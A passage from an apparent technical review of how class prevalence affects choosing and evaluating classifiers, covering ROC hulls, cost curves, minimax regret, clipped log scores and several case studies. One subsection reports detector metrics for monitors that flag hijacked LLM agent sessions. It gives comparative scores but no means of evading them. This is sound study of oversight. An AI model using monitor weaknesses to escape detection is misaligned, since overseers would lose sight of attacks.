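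The statistician David Hand made a similar criticism in terms of costs in 2009. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) restate it in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, arguing that under AUC, the seriousness of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm depends on the model being evaluated. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers, and AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Few papers used the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) or log loss, both of which penalise poor calibration.

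AUC does not detect poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives an example from intensive care, using a standard severity score to predict which patients would die in hospital. Both AUC and accuracy were higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. When the comparison used the same death rate for both groups, accuracy was lower for African American patients across the range of rates, so their apparent advantage in accuracy came from the difference in death rates. Their higher AUC reflected better separation of survivors from non-survivors, but the score's probabilities were badly miscalibrated for them. African American patients made up only about a tenth of a small public dataset, so the example is useful for illustrating the method but is weak evidence about the score itself.

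### Keeping every candidate that could win

If no single number is neutral, the team can postpone the choice and work out which candidates are still in the running. On the ROC graph these are the points that touch the stretched string, which Provost and Fawcett call the ROC convex hull. Each straight stretch of the hull corresponds to one prevalence, at which the classifiers at its two ends are equally accurate. With equal costs, the slope of the stretch is (1 − q) / q. For A and B the stretches are:

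| Stretch of the hull | Slope | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody to A | 30 | 3% |
| A to B | 3.75 | 21% |
| B to flag everyone | 0.11 | 90% |

A range of prevalences then corresponds to a part of the hull. If the team is sure that between 5% and 15% of patients will be infected, that part contains only A, and the team can choose A without further information. If the range is 15% to 30%, it contains both A and B, and the team has to choose between them or keep both. Provost and Fawcett propose keeping all the hull classifiers in one hybrid system and choosing among them when the conditions become known. The hybrid usually contains far fewer models than the team trained.

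If one candidate dominates all the others, it is the best choice at any prevalence, but this seems to be rare. Andrew Bradley compared six learning algorithms on six medical datasets and found that none dominated on any dataset. A later study of ten public datasets found a dominant algorithm on only one. On a set of satellite images, the best model changed six times across the full range of conditions, among four models. Some of the ROC curves were very close together, so choosing the wrong model might have made little difference. The method also treats the measured rates as exact, and some of the six changes may be noise.

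Classifiers are easier to compare over a range of prevalences on a plot of error rate against prevalence, which Drummond and Holte call a cost curve. Each classifier is a straight line on this plot, and the lower envelope, which follows the lowest line at each prevalence, corresponds exactly to the ROC convex hull. A scoring function with an adjustable threshold has one line per threshold, and these lines form their own envelope. The envelopes of A's and B's scoring functions cross at a prevalence of 21%. A team can mark its range on the prevalence axis and see which envelope is lower there and by how much, which is hard to judge from a ROC graph.

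Drummond and Holte quote an objection by Adams and Hand to averaging over all conditions. If the team knows that conditions will fall on one side of the crossing, a summary that also covers the other side is worthless, even if the team doesn't know exactly where on that side they will fall. AUC is such a summary for a clinic that expects a prevalence of 5% to 15%.

### Minimax regret

When the range includes a crossing, the team needs a rule for choosing a candidate. One option is minimax regret, which means choosing the candidate whose largest selection regret anywhere in the range is smallest. A candidate's regret is always largest at one end of the range, because its accuracy is a straight line in prevalence and the best available accuracy is a convex curve. The team therefore has to check only the two endpoints, however many candidates it has.

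| Range of prevalence | Worst regret of A | Worst regret of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 30 points, if everyone is infected | 8 points, if nobody is | B |
| 1% to 25% | 1.5 points, at 25% | 7.6 points, at 1% | A |

With two candidates, regret grows at the same rate on both sides of the prevalence where they are equally accurate, so the rule amounts to choosing whichever is more accurate at the midpoint of the range. The midpoints here are 50% and 13%. If the lower end stays at 1%, the choice changes from A to B once the upper end passes 41%.

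A third classifier can be the best compromise. Classifier D, with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95, is less accurate than A at 5% infected and less accurate than B at 45%, but its worst regret over that range is 1.9 points, compared with 9.1 for A and 6.1 for B. With three or more candidates, minimax regret and an average over the range can also lead to different choices, because in an average, gains elsewhere can offset a large loss at one end.

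A more cautious rule picks the candidate with the highest worst-case accuracy. For prevalences from 1% to 25%, it chooses B, whose accuracy is 90% throughout, while A's falls to 88.5% at the upper end. Choosing B gains 1.5 points at 25% prevalence but loses 7.6 points at 1%. Worst-case accuracy suits a team that has promised a minimum level of performance, while minimax regret suits one that wants to avoid discarding a classifier that turns out to be much better.

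Assigning patients at random can lower the worst regret further, though few clinics would want to explain to patients that their test was chosen at random. Provost and Fawcett point out that a system that chooses randomly between two classifiers can reach any point on the straight line between them, depending on the probabilities it uses. Randomly sending 79% of patients to B and 21% to A reduces the worst regret over all prevalences from 8 points to 6.3.

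In *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007) apply the criterion during training, using a neural network that minimises the largest regret over all possible class shares. The method works for any number of classes, and they report that it was robust and had advantages over other approaches. A team can include such a network among its candidates, but if the real range of prevalences is narrow, the network has the same drawback as balanced accuracy.

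### Averaging accuracy over a stated range

Minimax regret depends only on the two ends of the range, which are often the prevalences the team knows least about. Averaging accuracy uses the whole range, and for a fixed classifier the result equals its accuracy at the average prevalence. If the team will reset the threshold as prevalence changes, accuracy is no longer linear in prevalence, so its average generally differs from the accuracy at the average prevalence.

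*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* provides a formula for it, a clipped version of the log score (another name for log loss). The team gives a lower bound a and an upper bound b for the prevalence. The average is uniform over the log odds of the prevalence, not over the prevalence itself, because the prevalence of a disease can differ by a factor of ten or more between populations. Between 0.01% and 1%, for instance, about half the weight falls below 0.1%. The team then proceeds as follows:

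1. Convert each patient's score to the balanced scale, as for AUC.
2. Raise any score below 1 − b to 1 − b, and lower any score above 1 − a to 1 − a. Call the result s.
3. For each infected patient, take the logarithm of s / (1 − b). For each uninfected patient, take the logarithm of (1 − s) / a.
4. Average within each class, add the two averages, and divide by the log odds of b minus the log odds of a.

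With equal costs, the result is the average accuracy over the range. The clipping in step 2 removes score differences that cannot affect a decision. At prevalence q, the classifier flags everyone whose balanced score is above the corrected threshold, 1 − q. If q lies between 1% and 25%, it therefore never flags a patient with a balanced score below 0.75 and always flags one above 0.99.

| Measure | A's scoring function | B's scoring function |
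|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average accuracy, 1% to 25% infected | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Average accuracy, 10% to 60% infected | 87.3% | 90.3% |

B's function has the higher AUC whatever prevalence the clinic expects, but A's has the better clipped score for the low range and B's for the high range. A's lead in the low range is small because, when very few patients are infected, both functions are close to the rule that flags nobody.

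The clipped score uses the probabilities as the model outputs them, so miscalibration worsens the score only if the errors fall in the part of the scale where the team will make decisions. The ordinary log score also averages accuracy uniformly over log odds, but it covers every prevalence from almost zero to almost one, and most of that range is irrelevant to any particular clinic. Since the clipped score is a sum over patients, the team can compute a confidence interval by resampling the patients' individual contributions.

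The full formula allows for unequal error costs if the team can state their ratio. If the ratio is uncertain too, the formulas become much harder to interpret and compute. The paper also warns that with unequal costs the score can have high variance and may be biased. Flores and colleagues derive clipped scores for the reverse situation, where the prevalence is fixed and the team knows only a range for the costs.

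A classifier can also do well on average but fail a requirement in part of the range. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) studies hospital alarms, which staff stop responding to if too many are false. In a survey it cites, intensive care doctors in South Korea gave a median minimum precision of 28.5%. The paper ranks classifiers by averaging over a chosen distribution of error costs, but counts only those that meet a minimum precision and do not raise more alarms than staff can handle. Checking either limit requires a known prevalence, so a team that knows only a range has to check both ends. A meets the 28.5% requirement when more than about 1.3% of patients are infected, but B meets it only above 4.2%. A clinic that expects between 1% and 25% might rule B out for that reason alone.

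### Where the range should come from

Every method in this section except the full hull depends on the range of prevalences, and the choice between A and B changes with that range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* suggests asking experts, running surveys, or using earlier estimates, and notes that even very conservative bounds usually exclude most of the possible prevalences. For a seasonal infection, the lowest and highest monthly shares from past years are a natural start. If the classifier will go to many clinics, the spread between clinics also matters. A team that has a small unlabelled batch can use a quantifier's confidence interval as the range.

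The validation prevalence is a good centre for the range of prevalences only if the validation set is a random sample of the kind of patients expected in deployment, which a case-control sample is not.

Widening the range to be safe can also lead to the wrong choice. With a range from 0% to 100%, the team picks B even if it could have ruled out every prevalence at which B is better. The team should fix the range before it sees the candidates' scores. Otherwise it can, perhaps without noticing, settle on a range that favours the model it already prefers. Brabec and colleagues describe the same danger for a single test prevalence.

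### When testing at many prevalences adds information

Researchers who evaluate quantifiers routinely test them at many prevalences. They usually follow the artificial prevalence protocol, drawing many samples from one labelled test set, each with a prevalence set in advance, for example in even steps from 0% to 100% or at random. The quantifier estimates the prevalence of each sample, and the researchers average its errors. Volpi and colleagues tested their accuracy predictors this way.

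For a quantifier, the samples add information because its error is not a straight line in q. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) shows that when the unadjusted share of flagged cases is the estimate, the absolute error is V-shaped in the true prevalence, reaching zero where false alarms and misses cancel. B's error is zero at 50% prevalence, 10 points at either extreme, and 5 points on average over all prevalences, so a researcher who tested B only on balanced data would wrongly conclude that counting its flags gives the exact prevalence.

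By the same reasoning, the protocol adds no information about the average accuracy of a fixed classifier, but it does help a team evaluate a procedure that reacts to each batch, such as one that estimates the prevalence and resets its threshold, or one that picks a new classifier every week. Such a procedure can fail at some prevalences and not at others, and its errors depend on the batch size, so the team should draw samples as large as the batches it expects. It should also draw them from its stated range of prevalences. Otherwise, it may choose a method because it works well at 70% infected, for a clinic that never sees more than 20%.

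F1's average over prevalences also differs from its value at the average prevalence. B's F1 is 0.90 at 50% infected but averages 0.84 over all prevalences. The team doesn't need resampling to calculate a fixed classifier's F1 at every prevalence, because it can use the TPR and FPR. Resampling also reuses the same infected and healthy patients at every prevalence, so these rates change only through sampling noise, and the team cannot learn from it whether they would be the same for new patients.

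## How often the choice goes wrong, and by how much

Whether the validation winner remains the best candidate depends on the other candidates and on the class prevalences in deployment. Two measures describe the effect of choosing wrongly across many deployments, or across many batches within one. The selection-change rate is the share of deployments or batches in which validating under deployment conditions would have led the team to choose a different candidate. Average selection regret is the average accuracy lost by using the chosen candidate instead of the best one, counting zero when the chosen candidate was best.

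How often the choice goes wrong and by how much both depend heavily on which prevalences are included. Suppose a team chose classifier A when the infection prevalence was 10%, knows both classifiers' rates exactly, and then encounters every prevalence in some range equally often.

| Deployment prevalence | Share of batches where B is better | Average regret from keeping A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0% | 0 |
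| 1% to 25% | 16% | 0.1 points |
| 1% to 50% | 59% | 3.2 points |
| 0% to 100% | 79% | 11.8 points |

Every row uses the same classifiers, but an experimenter who samples the whole range of prevalences will report a serious problem, while one who stays between 5% and 15% will report none.

### Changed choices that cost nothing

If the classifiers' rates are known exactly, a team always gains by switching to the better classifier for the new prevalence. Real validation sets are small, so switching can also make results worse or make no difference. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured how far the two numbers can diverge under a different kind of mismatch. They studied sequences of measurements with gaps, where the gaps in the validation data differ from those in deployment.

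In one experiment, researchers removed 5% to 30% of the measurements from the validation and test sequences of 64 public datasets, either at scattered points or in one continuous block. They filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the remaining points and left the training data complete. On each masked validation set, they used balanced accuracy to choose among three classifiers: a nearest-neighbour method, a random forest that uses ten summary statistics, and MiniRocket, which passes each sequence through thousands of small filters and feeds the results to a linear classifier. They then compared two choices on the same test set: the classifier chosen on validation data with the same kind of gap as the test data, and the one chosen on validation data with the other kind.

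Using the wrong kind of gap changed the choice of classifier in 1,364 of 3,840 comparisons (35.5%). The classifier chosen this way was worse in 58.3% of those cases, better in 37.3% and equally good in 4.4%. The mismatch therefore led to a worse classifier in about 21% of all comparisons and a better one in about 13%. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points where the choice changed, and 1.14 points overall.

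| Measurements missing | Choice changed | Average loss from the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.3% | none (−0.03 points) |
| 10% | 27.8% | 0.61 points |
| 20% | 36.9% | 1.19 points |
| 30% | 48.1% | 2.46 points |

The first row shows most clearly that counting changes can mislead, because one choice in five changed with no measurable loss. Some of these changes come from ties, which occurred in 13% to 20% of validation runs and which Zhao and colleagues broke at random. Others are between classifiers that perform about equally well.

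A mismatch can lead to a better classifier because validation on small samples is unreliable even with the right kind of gap. With matching gaps, the chosen classifier was not the best of the three in 27% of runs with scattered gaps and 33% of runs with blocks, and the average regret was 2.06 and 2.49 points, respectively. The mismatch increased this regret by about half.

The loss also depended on how much worse the alternatives were. MiniRocket was usually the best classifier when the test sequences had scattered gaps. Validating on blocks selected the other two classifiers more often, and when selected, they averaged 10.5 and 14.5 points below the best classifier on the scattered-gap tests. Validating on scattered gaps favoured MiniRocket, which was also close to the best on blocks, so the average loss on blocks was only 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

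None of these percentages estimates how often a change in prevalence alters which classifier is chosen. Removing measurements at random keeps the class shares the same but changes the feature distribution within each class, so the TPR and TNR from the validation set no longer hold.

### Choosing for each batch on 29 datasets

Volpi and colleagues tested selection under prior probability shift, using their procedure that picks a new classifier for each batch. They took datasets from the UCI repository with at least 6 features and 800 cases. The paper's text gives the number of datasets as 25, but the results table lists 29. The datasets have 2 to 26 classes.

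They split the data as in their first tests of LEAP and trained the same four kinds of classifier, each with many hyperparameter settings. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 bags of 100 cases, sampling with replacement from the 30% held out for testing. They chose each bag's class shares at random, with every possible mix equally likely, and drew the cases within each class from the same pool, so only the prevalences changed.

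For all 1,000 bags, ordinary selection kept the candidate with the highest validation accuracy. Batch-wise selection used O-LEAP predictions to choose a candidate for each bag. The table gives accuracy averaged over all datasets.

| | Logistic regression | k-nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Neural network | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.743 | |
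| Chosen by validation accuracy | 0.706 | 0.703 | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.745 |
| Chosen for each bag | | | | | 0.771 |

Batch-wise selection beat ordinary selection by 2.2 points. The lead would be 2.6 points using the printed average of 0.745 for ordinary selection, but the 29 individual results average 0.749. Ordinary selection was hardly better than a neural network with default settings, so searching for the best validation accuracy gained almost nothing under shifts this large.

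Results varied widely around the average. Batch-wise selection was better on 15 datasets, worse on 12 and equal on 2, about what chance would give. On 17 datasets the two methods were within one point of each other, and the median difference was 0.1 points. The five largest gains and the four largest losses are listed below.

| Dataset | Chosen by validation accuracy | Chosen for each bag | Difference |
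|---|---|---|---|
| german | 0.496 | 0.769 | +27.3 points |
| abalone | 0.090 | 0.233 | +14.3 points |
| yeast | 0.641 | 0.756 | +11.5 points |
| cmc | 0.475 | 0.547 | +7.2 points |
| academic-success | 0.669 | 0.736 | +6.7 points |
| mhr | 0.810 | 0.795 | −1.5 points |
| poker-hand | 0.150 | 0.134 | −1.6 points |
| phishing | 0.806 | 0.743 | −6.3 points |
| wine-quality | 0.423 | 0.349 | −7.4 points |

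The mean gain across all 29 datasets is 2.2 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a gain. The first three datasets account for more than four fifths of the total gain. Without them, the average gain is about 0.5 points.

Volpi and colleagues also compared batch-wise selection with every other method in their table, including the default settings. Batch-wise selection had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 29 datasets. They write that on most of the other 16 it was not significantly different from the best method, but the table marks only 5 of them that way.

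Batch-wise selection is also less steady. On the dry-bean dataset both methods average 0.938, but the standard deviation between bags is 0.027 for ordinary selection and 0.073 for batch-wise selection, which must have chosen a much worse classifier for some bags. A likely cause is the winner's curse. For every bag, batch-wise selection picks the classifier with the highest of at least 95 predicted accuracies, and some of those predictions are too high by chance. Switching classifiers between bags can only do harm when one classifier is good at every mix of classes.

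### The gap to the best possible choice

To measure regret, Volpi and colleagues compared each method with an oracle that always picks the candidate with the highest true accuracy on the bag. They plotted accuracy against the size of the shift, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares in training and in the bag. When the shift was small, ordinary selection came close to the oracle and most methods performed alike. As the shift grew, ordinary selection fell well behind, but they describe the oracle's lead over batch-wise selection as "fairly narrow".

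They report regret only as curves, without an overall average, and do not count how often the chosen classifier changed. The curves also combine different datasets. Prevalence can shift by at most 50 percentage points in a dataset with two equally common classes, but by up to 99 in one with 1% positives, so the right-hand end of the plot, where shifts are largest, comes mainly from imbalanced datasets. Those datasets may be harder or easier to classify for reasons other than the shift.

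Part of the gap to the oracle is luck that no method could predict. Suppose two equally good candidates disagree on 10 of the 100 cases in a bag, and each is equally likely to be right on any of them. The one that does better on the bag will score 1.2 points above their true accuracy on average. An oracle choosing among 95 to 440 candidates has far more chances to benefit from such luck, so the gap overstates the regret that a team could avoid.

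### What the experiment cannot separate

Drawing every class mix with equal probability tests the full range of shifts, but few clinics would see them all. For a two-class problem, half of the test bags have more than 50% positives, no matter how rare positives were in the validation set.

A fixed classifier's accuracy averaged over all class mixes is its balanced accuracy, so this design in effect tests the ordinary candidate on balanced accuracy, although Volpi and colleagues chose it by its accuracy at the validation prevalence. They did not include the natural baseline, which is to select by balanced accuracy on the validation set. If that baseline did as well as batch-wise selection, the gain would come from no longer favouring the common classes rather than from adapting to each bag.

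On the german dataset, the classifier chosen by validation accuracy has a mean accuracy of 0.496 across bags, with a standard deviation of 0.291. A classifier that gives every case the same label would have almost the same figures, because its accuracy equals that class's share of the bag, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Such a classifier can have high validation accuracy if the class it predicts is common in the validation set, but its balanced accuracy is always 0.5, so a team that selected on balanced accuracy would probably have rejected it.

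The score of 0.769 for batch-wise selection on german is also less impressive than it looks, because any method that can tell which class dominates a bag can score well by predicting that class. If a team knew which of the two classes was more common in each bag and gave every case that label, it would average 0.75 without looking at any features. On cmc, which has three classes, the same rule would average 0.61, more than the 0.547 that batch-wise selection achieved.

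The published results give a rough idea of how much a better fixed choice would have helped. The table lists eight fixed classifiers per dataset, four with default settings and four chosen by validation accuracy within their type. The best of the eight on each dataset, picked with hindsight, average 0.767, compared with 0.771 for batch-wise selection. Picking with hindsight slightly overstates how well a fixed choice would do. But none of the eight was chosen for balanced accuracy, and the full set of candidates may contain better ones.

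Threshold correction is the other missing baseline. A team could keep the validation winner, estimate each bag's prevalence with the same quantifier, and correct the winner's probabilities with Bayes' rule. Comparing this with batch-wise selection would show whether the team needs to store more than one model. Many of the candidates differ only in their class weights, and changing those mostly has the same effect as moving the threshold, so batch-wise selection may often have been choosing a threshold. The gain would come from better thresholds if the corrected winner were as accurate as batch-wise selection, but if batch-wise selection were still more accurate, some of the gain would come from switching to a scoring function that suits the new prevalence.

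The 1,000 bags for each dataset are drawn from one set of test cases and use one set of trained candidates, so they show how accuracy varies with the class mix but not with the training sample. The smallest dataset has 830 cases, so its 1,000 bags reuse about 250 test cases. Repeating the split and drawing prevalences from a narrower range would better indicate how the method would perform in a clinic.

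### Endoscopy systems that change places

In RARE25, a competition on Barrett's oesophagus, changing the class prevalence changed the winner on one measure. Jaspers and colleagues scored the 11 final entries on the same images at two prevalences. The full test set has 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with early cancerous changes, so 12% are positive. They also created 1,000 resampled test sets, each with every normal image but only enough positives to give 100 normal images per positive.

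| Measure | Best entry, 12% positive | Best entry, 100 normal images per positive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at a TPR of 90% | IMSY, 0.320 | IMSY, 0.035 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | IMSY, 0.822 | UT, 0.532 |

IMSY is a team from the German Cancer Research Center, and UT is a team from the University of Tokyo. IMSY ranked first on precision at both prevalences. Apart from sampling noise, this had to happen, because changing the prevalence doesn't change the precision ranking of entries with the same TPR. IMSY's precision was about nine times lower at the lower prevalence, even though the system had not changed. Both precision values are consistent with a system that flags about 27% of normal images.

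The area under the precision-recall curve also includes strict thresholds, where a system flags only its highest-scoring images. Differences at these thresholds matter much more when positives are rare. If a system that finds half the cancers cuts its FPR from 1% to 0.1%, its precision rises from 87% to 99% at 12% positives, but from 33% to 83% at 100 negatives per positive. UT's system probably raised fewer false alarms among its highest scores, which would help it little on the full test set but a great deal at the lower prevalence.

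The change of winner held in nearly all the resampled sets. UT had the largest area in 58.0% of them, the Korean team MEDAI in 40.2% and a third team in 1.4%, so IMSY can have led in at most 0.4%. The ranking on precision, the main competition score, was less settled, with IMSY leading in 60.0% of the sets and UT in 30.0%.

A hospital that chose by area would therefore pick a different system at 12% prevalence than at 1%. How much that choice matters depends on how the hospital will use the system. If it needs to find 90% of cancers, IMSY's precision is about 17% higher than UT's in relative terms, but more than 96 of every 100 alarms would be false with either system.

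### Detecting rare attacks on AI agents

Choosing by AUC can also favour the system that does worse when positives are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compares systems that read the record of an AI agent's session and flag those in which an attacker has taken control. They include a logistic regression on ten simple features of the session, such as its length, and a published monitor that uses a large language model to judge each action. The test set has 831 attacked sessions and 825 others, but Abbasi and colleagues also calculated the scores for much lower attack rates.

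| Measure | Logistic regression | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.830 | 0.856 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, 10% attacked | 0.403 | 0.338 |
| The same, 2% attacked | 0.152 | 0.089 |
| The same, 1% attacked | 0.098 | 0.048 |
| Precision at 2% attacked, threshold set for a TPR of 80% in training | 0.054 | 0.083 |

The monitor has the higher AUC but the smaller area under the precision-recall curve at every low attack rate. At 2%, the confidence intervals for the two precision-recall areas do not overlap, while those for AUC do. Abbasi and colleagues do not report precision-recall areas for the balanced test set, so their results show that the two measures disagree but not at what prevalence the ranking changes.

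The last row reverses the order again. At the thresholds set in training, the two systems have similar TPRs, 0.795 for the regression and 0.769 for the monitor, but the monitor's FPR is 0.173 compared with 0.284. By the crossing formula, the monitor is more accurate at these thresholds up to a prevalence of about 81%. The regression's advantage must therefore lie at stricter thresholds, where it flags fewer sessions. Which system is better depends on how many alerts a security team can investigate.

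Abbasi and colleagues calculated the low-prevalence scores by keeping every session and putting the new prevalence into the formula for precision. In an earlier version, they had discarded attacked sessions to reach the new prevalence. Discarding sessions made the confidence interval for one detector at 2% prevalence 2.46 times as wide, which supports the advice to reweight cases rather than discard them.

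### Language models and unreliable sources

The same crossing can occur outside classification. A language model that answers questions with the help of retrieved documents has two sources, the documents and what it learned in training. When they disagree, some methods follow the document and others trust the model's memory. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, treat the share of correct contexts as the prevalence, where a context is the retrieved information the model receives. If a method behaves the same way on correct contexts however common they are, and likewise on wrong ones, then

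score = share correct × score on correct contexts + share wrong × score on wrong contexts

This is the accuracy formula with the two kinds of context in place of the two classes. Pham Van and Tran score a method by the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so a score can be negative. A question the method declines to answer counts as zero.

The GRACE benchmark keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. It tests thirteen methods, some on two language models and some on only one. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the larger model, the methods that follow the context or let the model choose scored 64 to 72 on correct contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8. GenRead, which ignores the context, scored 1 and −2.

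A context-following method in the middle of the first group, with scores of 68 on correct contexts and −64 on wrong ones, would beat Astute RAG only when more than two thirds of the contexts are correct. GenRead would beat Astute RAG only when fewer than about 13% are correct. Between those points, Astute RAG would be the best of the three. A team that tested only on reliable documents would choose the context-following method, which would score −31 if 25% of contexts were correct, while Astute RAG would score 4.

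Pham Van and Tran built a system that is given the share of contexts that are correct and uses it to adjust how much weight it gives the context. It applies the same correction to the odds that a classifier needs when prevalence changes. When 10%, 25% and 50% of contexts were correct, it beat the best other method at each share by 25.7, 25.8 and 21.3 points with Qwen, and by 10.7, 11.7 and 4.4 points with the smaller Llama model. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the context is already the right policy.

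In those tests, the system received the true share of correct contexts, which a team in practice would have to estimate, and only that share changed between mixtures. On ClashEval, an outside test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system's probabilities were badly calibrated, and with Llama it scored −29.1, compared with −9.5 for GenRead. These experiments show that the best method depends on the share of correct contexts, but they don't measure how often teams have chosen the wrong one.

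### Estimating the rate for one deployment

None of these studies followed classifiers in real use and counted how often the validation winner was the wrong choice. They all created their test conditions by resampling a labelled set, removing measurements, altering documents or putting a new prevalence into a formula. The medical imaging experiments of Godau and colleagues do not measure this rate either, because they did not involve choosing among candidates. To measure it in practice, teams would have to keep their rejected candidates, record the prevalence over time, and label enough deployment cases to compare the candidates again.

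A team can still estimate the selection-change rate for its own deployment if it has records of past prevalence. Suppose a clinic chose A at 10% prevalence, and its monthly shares of infected patients over the last year, from lowest to highest, were 4%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 18%, 24%, 30% and 35%. B would have been better in the three months with the highest prevalence, so the selection-change rate is 25%. The regret in those months is 1.1, 3.4 and 5.3 points, and the average over all twelve months is 0.8 points.

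If outbreaks also bring in more patients, the clinic should weight the months by the number of patients. If each of the three worst months had three times as many patients as an ordinary month, half of the year's patients would have come in a month when B was better, and the average regret per patient would be 1.6 points. The clinic could have avoided this loss by switching to B for those three months, or by choosing a classifier such as D that is never far behind.

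With 100 infected patients in the validation set, the prevalence at which A and B perform equally well could be between about 17% and 29%. B would have been better in four of the twelve months if it were 17%, and in two if it were 29%. The clinic can repeat the calculation on bootstrap samples of its validation set to see how much the rate and the regret vary. It can use the results as a forecast for the coming year only if prevalences are similar to last year's and the TPR and TNR don't change.

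## When more than the prevalence changes

All the remedies so far assume that each class looks the same in deployment as in validation. If a virus mutates or a hospital buys a new scanner, infected patients may produce different inputs, and the TPR and TNR from the validation set no longer describe the classifier. Reweighting, quantification and LEAP still return estimates, and a team cannot tell from the estimates alone that they are wrong.

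### A falling TPR looks like a falling prevalence

Suppose half of the patients in an outbreak are infected, and a new variant has changed the symptoms. Classifier A now flags 40% of infected patients instead of 60%, and its FPR is still 0.02. The team doesn't know that A is missing more infections and keeps using the validation rates.

| A, 50% infected | TPR still 0.60 | TPR now 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
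| Share of patients flagged | 31% | 21% |
| Prevalence estimated by the adjusted count | 50% | 33% |
| Accuracy predicted by LEAP | 79% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 79% | 69% |

The adjusted count works back from the flagged share to the prevalence, so the infections that A now misses lower the estimate to about two thirds of the true prevalence, whatever that is. LEAP uses this estimate to predict A's accuracy. Because A is most accurate when infections are rare, the low estimate raises LEAP's prediction for A by 7 points, while A's real accuracy falls by 10.

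A larger batch only makes the team more confident in the wrong answer. If the team treated the validation rates as exact, then with 10,000 patients it would estimate that the prevalence is between 31% and 34%.

The error can also change the choice of classifier. Suppose B's rates have not changed and 30% of patients are infected. The estimate from A's labels is just under 20%, below the 21% crossing, so the team keeps A. A's accuracy is 80.6% and B's is 90%, a loss of 9.4 points. If A's TPR had not changed, the loss would have been 3.4 points.

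Knowing the true prevalence helps but does not solve the problem. If hospital records show that 20% of patients are infected, reweighting the validation results to that prevalence gives 90.4% accuracy for A and 90.0% for B, so the team picks A. But A's real accuracy is 86.4%, and B is the better choice, because the prevalence above which B is more accurate has fallen from 21% to 14%.

If the variant also lowers B's TPR by 0.20, the crossing stays at 21%. A team that knows the prevalence then overestimates both accuracies but still picks the better classifier.

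### When to expect constant error rates

Researchers had promoted ROC graphs partly because a classifier's point on the graph stays where it is when the class distribution changes. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, part of an exchange in *Machine Learning*, Webb and Ting (2005) advised caution when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the class depends causally on the attributes the classifier uses.

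Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, describe the example at the centre of the dispute. A golfer plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Suppose a classifier sees only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day. It never misses a game, so its TPR is always 1. Its other rates depend on why the golfer plays more often, as these invented figures show. They assume that weather and commitments are independent.

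| | Days with golf | FPR | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the days pleasant, half free | 25% | 0.33 | 75% |
| Better weather: 80% pleasant, half free | 40% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Fewer commitments: half pleasant, 80% free | 40% | 0.17 | 90% |

Reweighting the first row to 40% prevalence gives an accuracy of 80%, which is wrong for both of the other rows. Those two rows have the same prevalence, so the team could not work out which accuracy to expect even from a perfect estimate of it.

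Fawcett and Flach accept that the TPR and FPR can change with prevalence when the attributes cause the class, but they reply that in many problems the class causes the attributes. For example, an infection causes symptoms. In manufacturing, an underheated element leaves an uneven coating on fluorescent tubes. As the elements age, they fail more often, but the defect looks the same. In both examples, the TPR and FPR should stay the same when the prevalence changes, as long as the infectious organism does not mutate.

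They concede Webb and Ting's other point, that error rates can change even when the class causes the behaviour. Mobile phone fraud is such a case, and its legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies. If one group grows faster than the others, the error rates may change, as they did in the earlier example of flu patients among the uninfected.

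The two papers therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how often the assumption fails. Fawcett and Flach say it is impossible to state which direction of causation is more common in machine learning research. The direction is a reason to expect constant rates but does not guarantee them, because other things also affect the attributes. The infected class changed during the COVID-19 epidemic, although an epidemic is the textbook case of prior probability shift. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) points out that changes in the share of positive cases coincided with changes in treatment, in the ages of infected people and in the virus itself.

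### Blood cells from a different scanner

A white blood cell's type largely determines how it looks under a microscope, so the class causes the image. But the image also depends on the stain and the scanner. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested how model selection is affected when the stain or scanner changes, with and without a change in the class mix.

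Their candidates were 15 encoders, neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a logistic regression on its output to recognise five types of white blood cell, using images from one collection. They then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to three collections made with other equipment. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five types.

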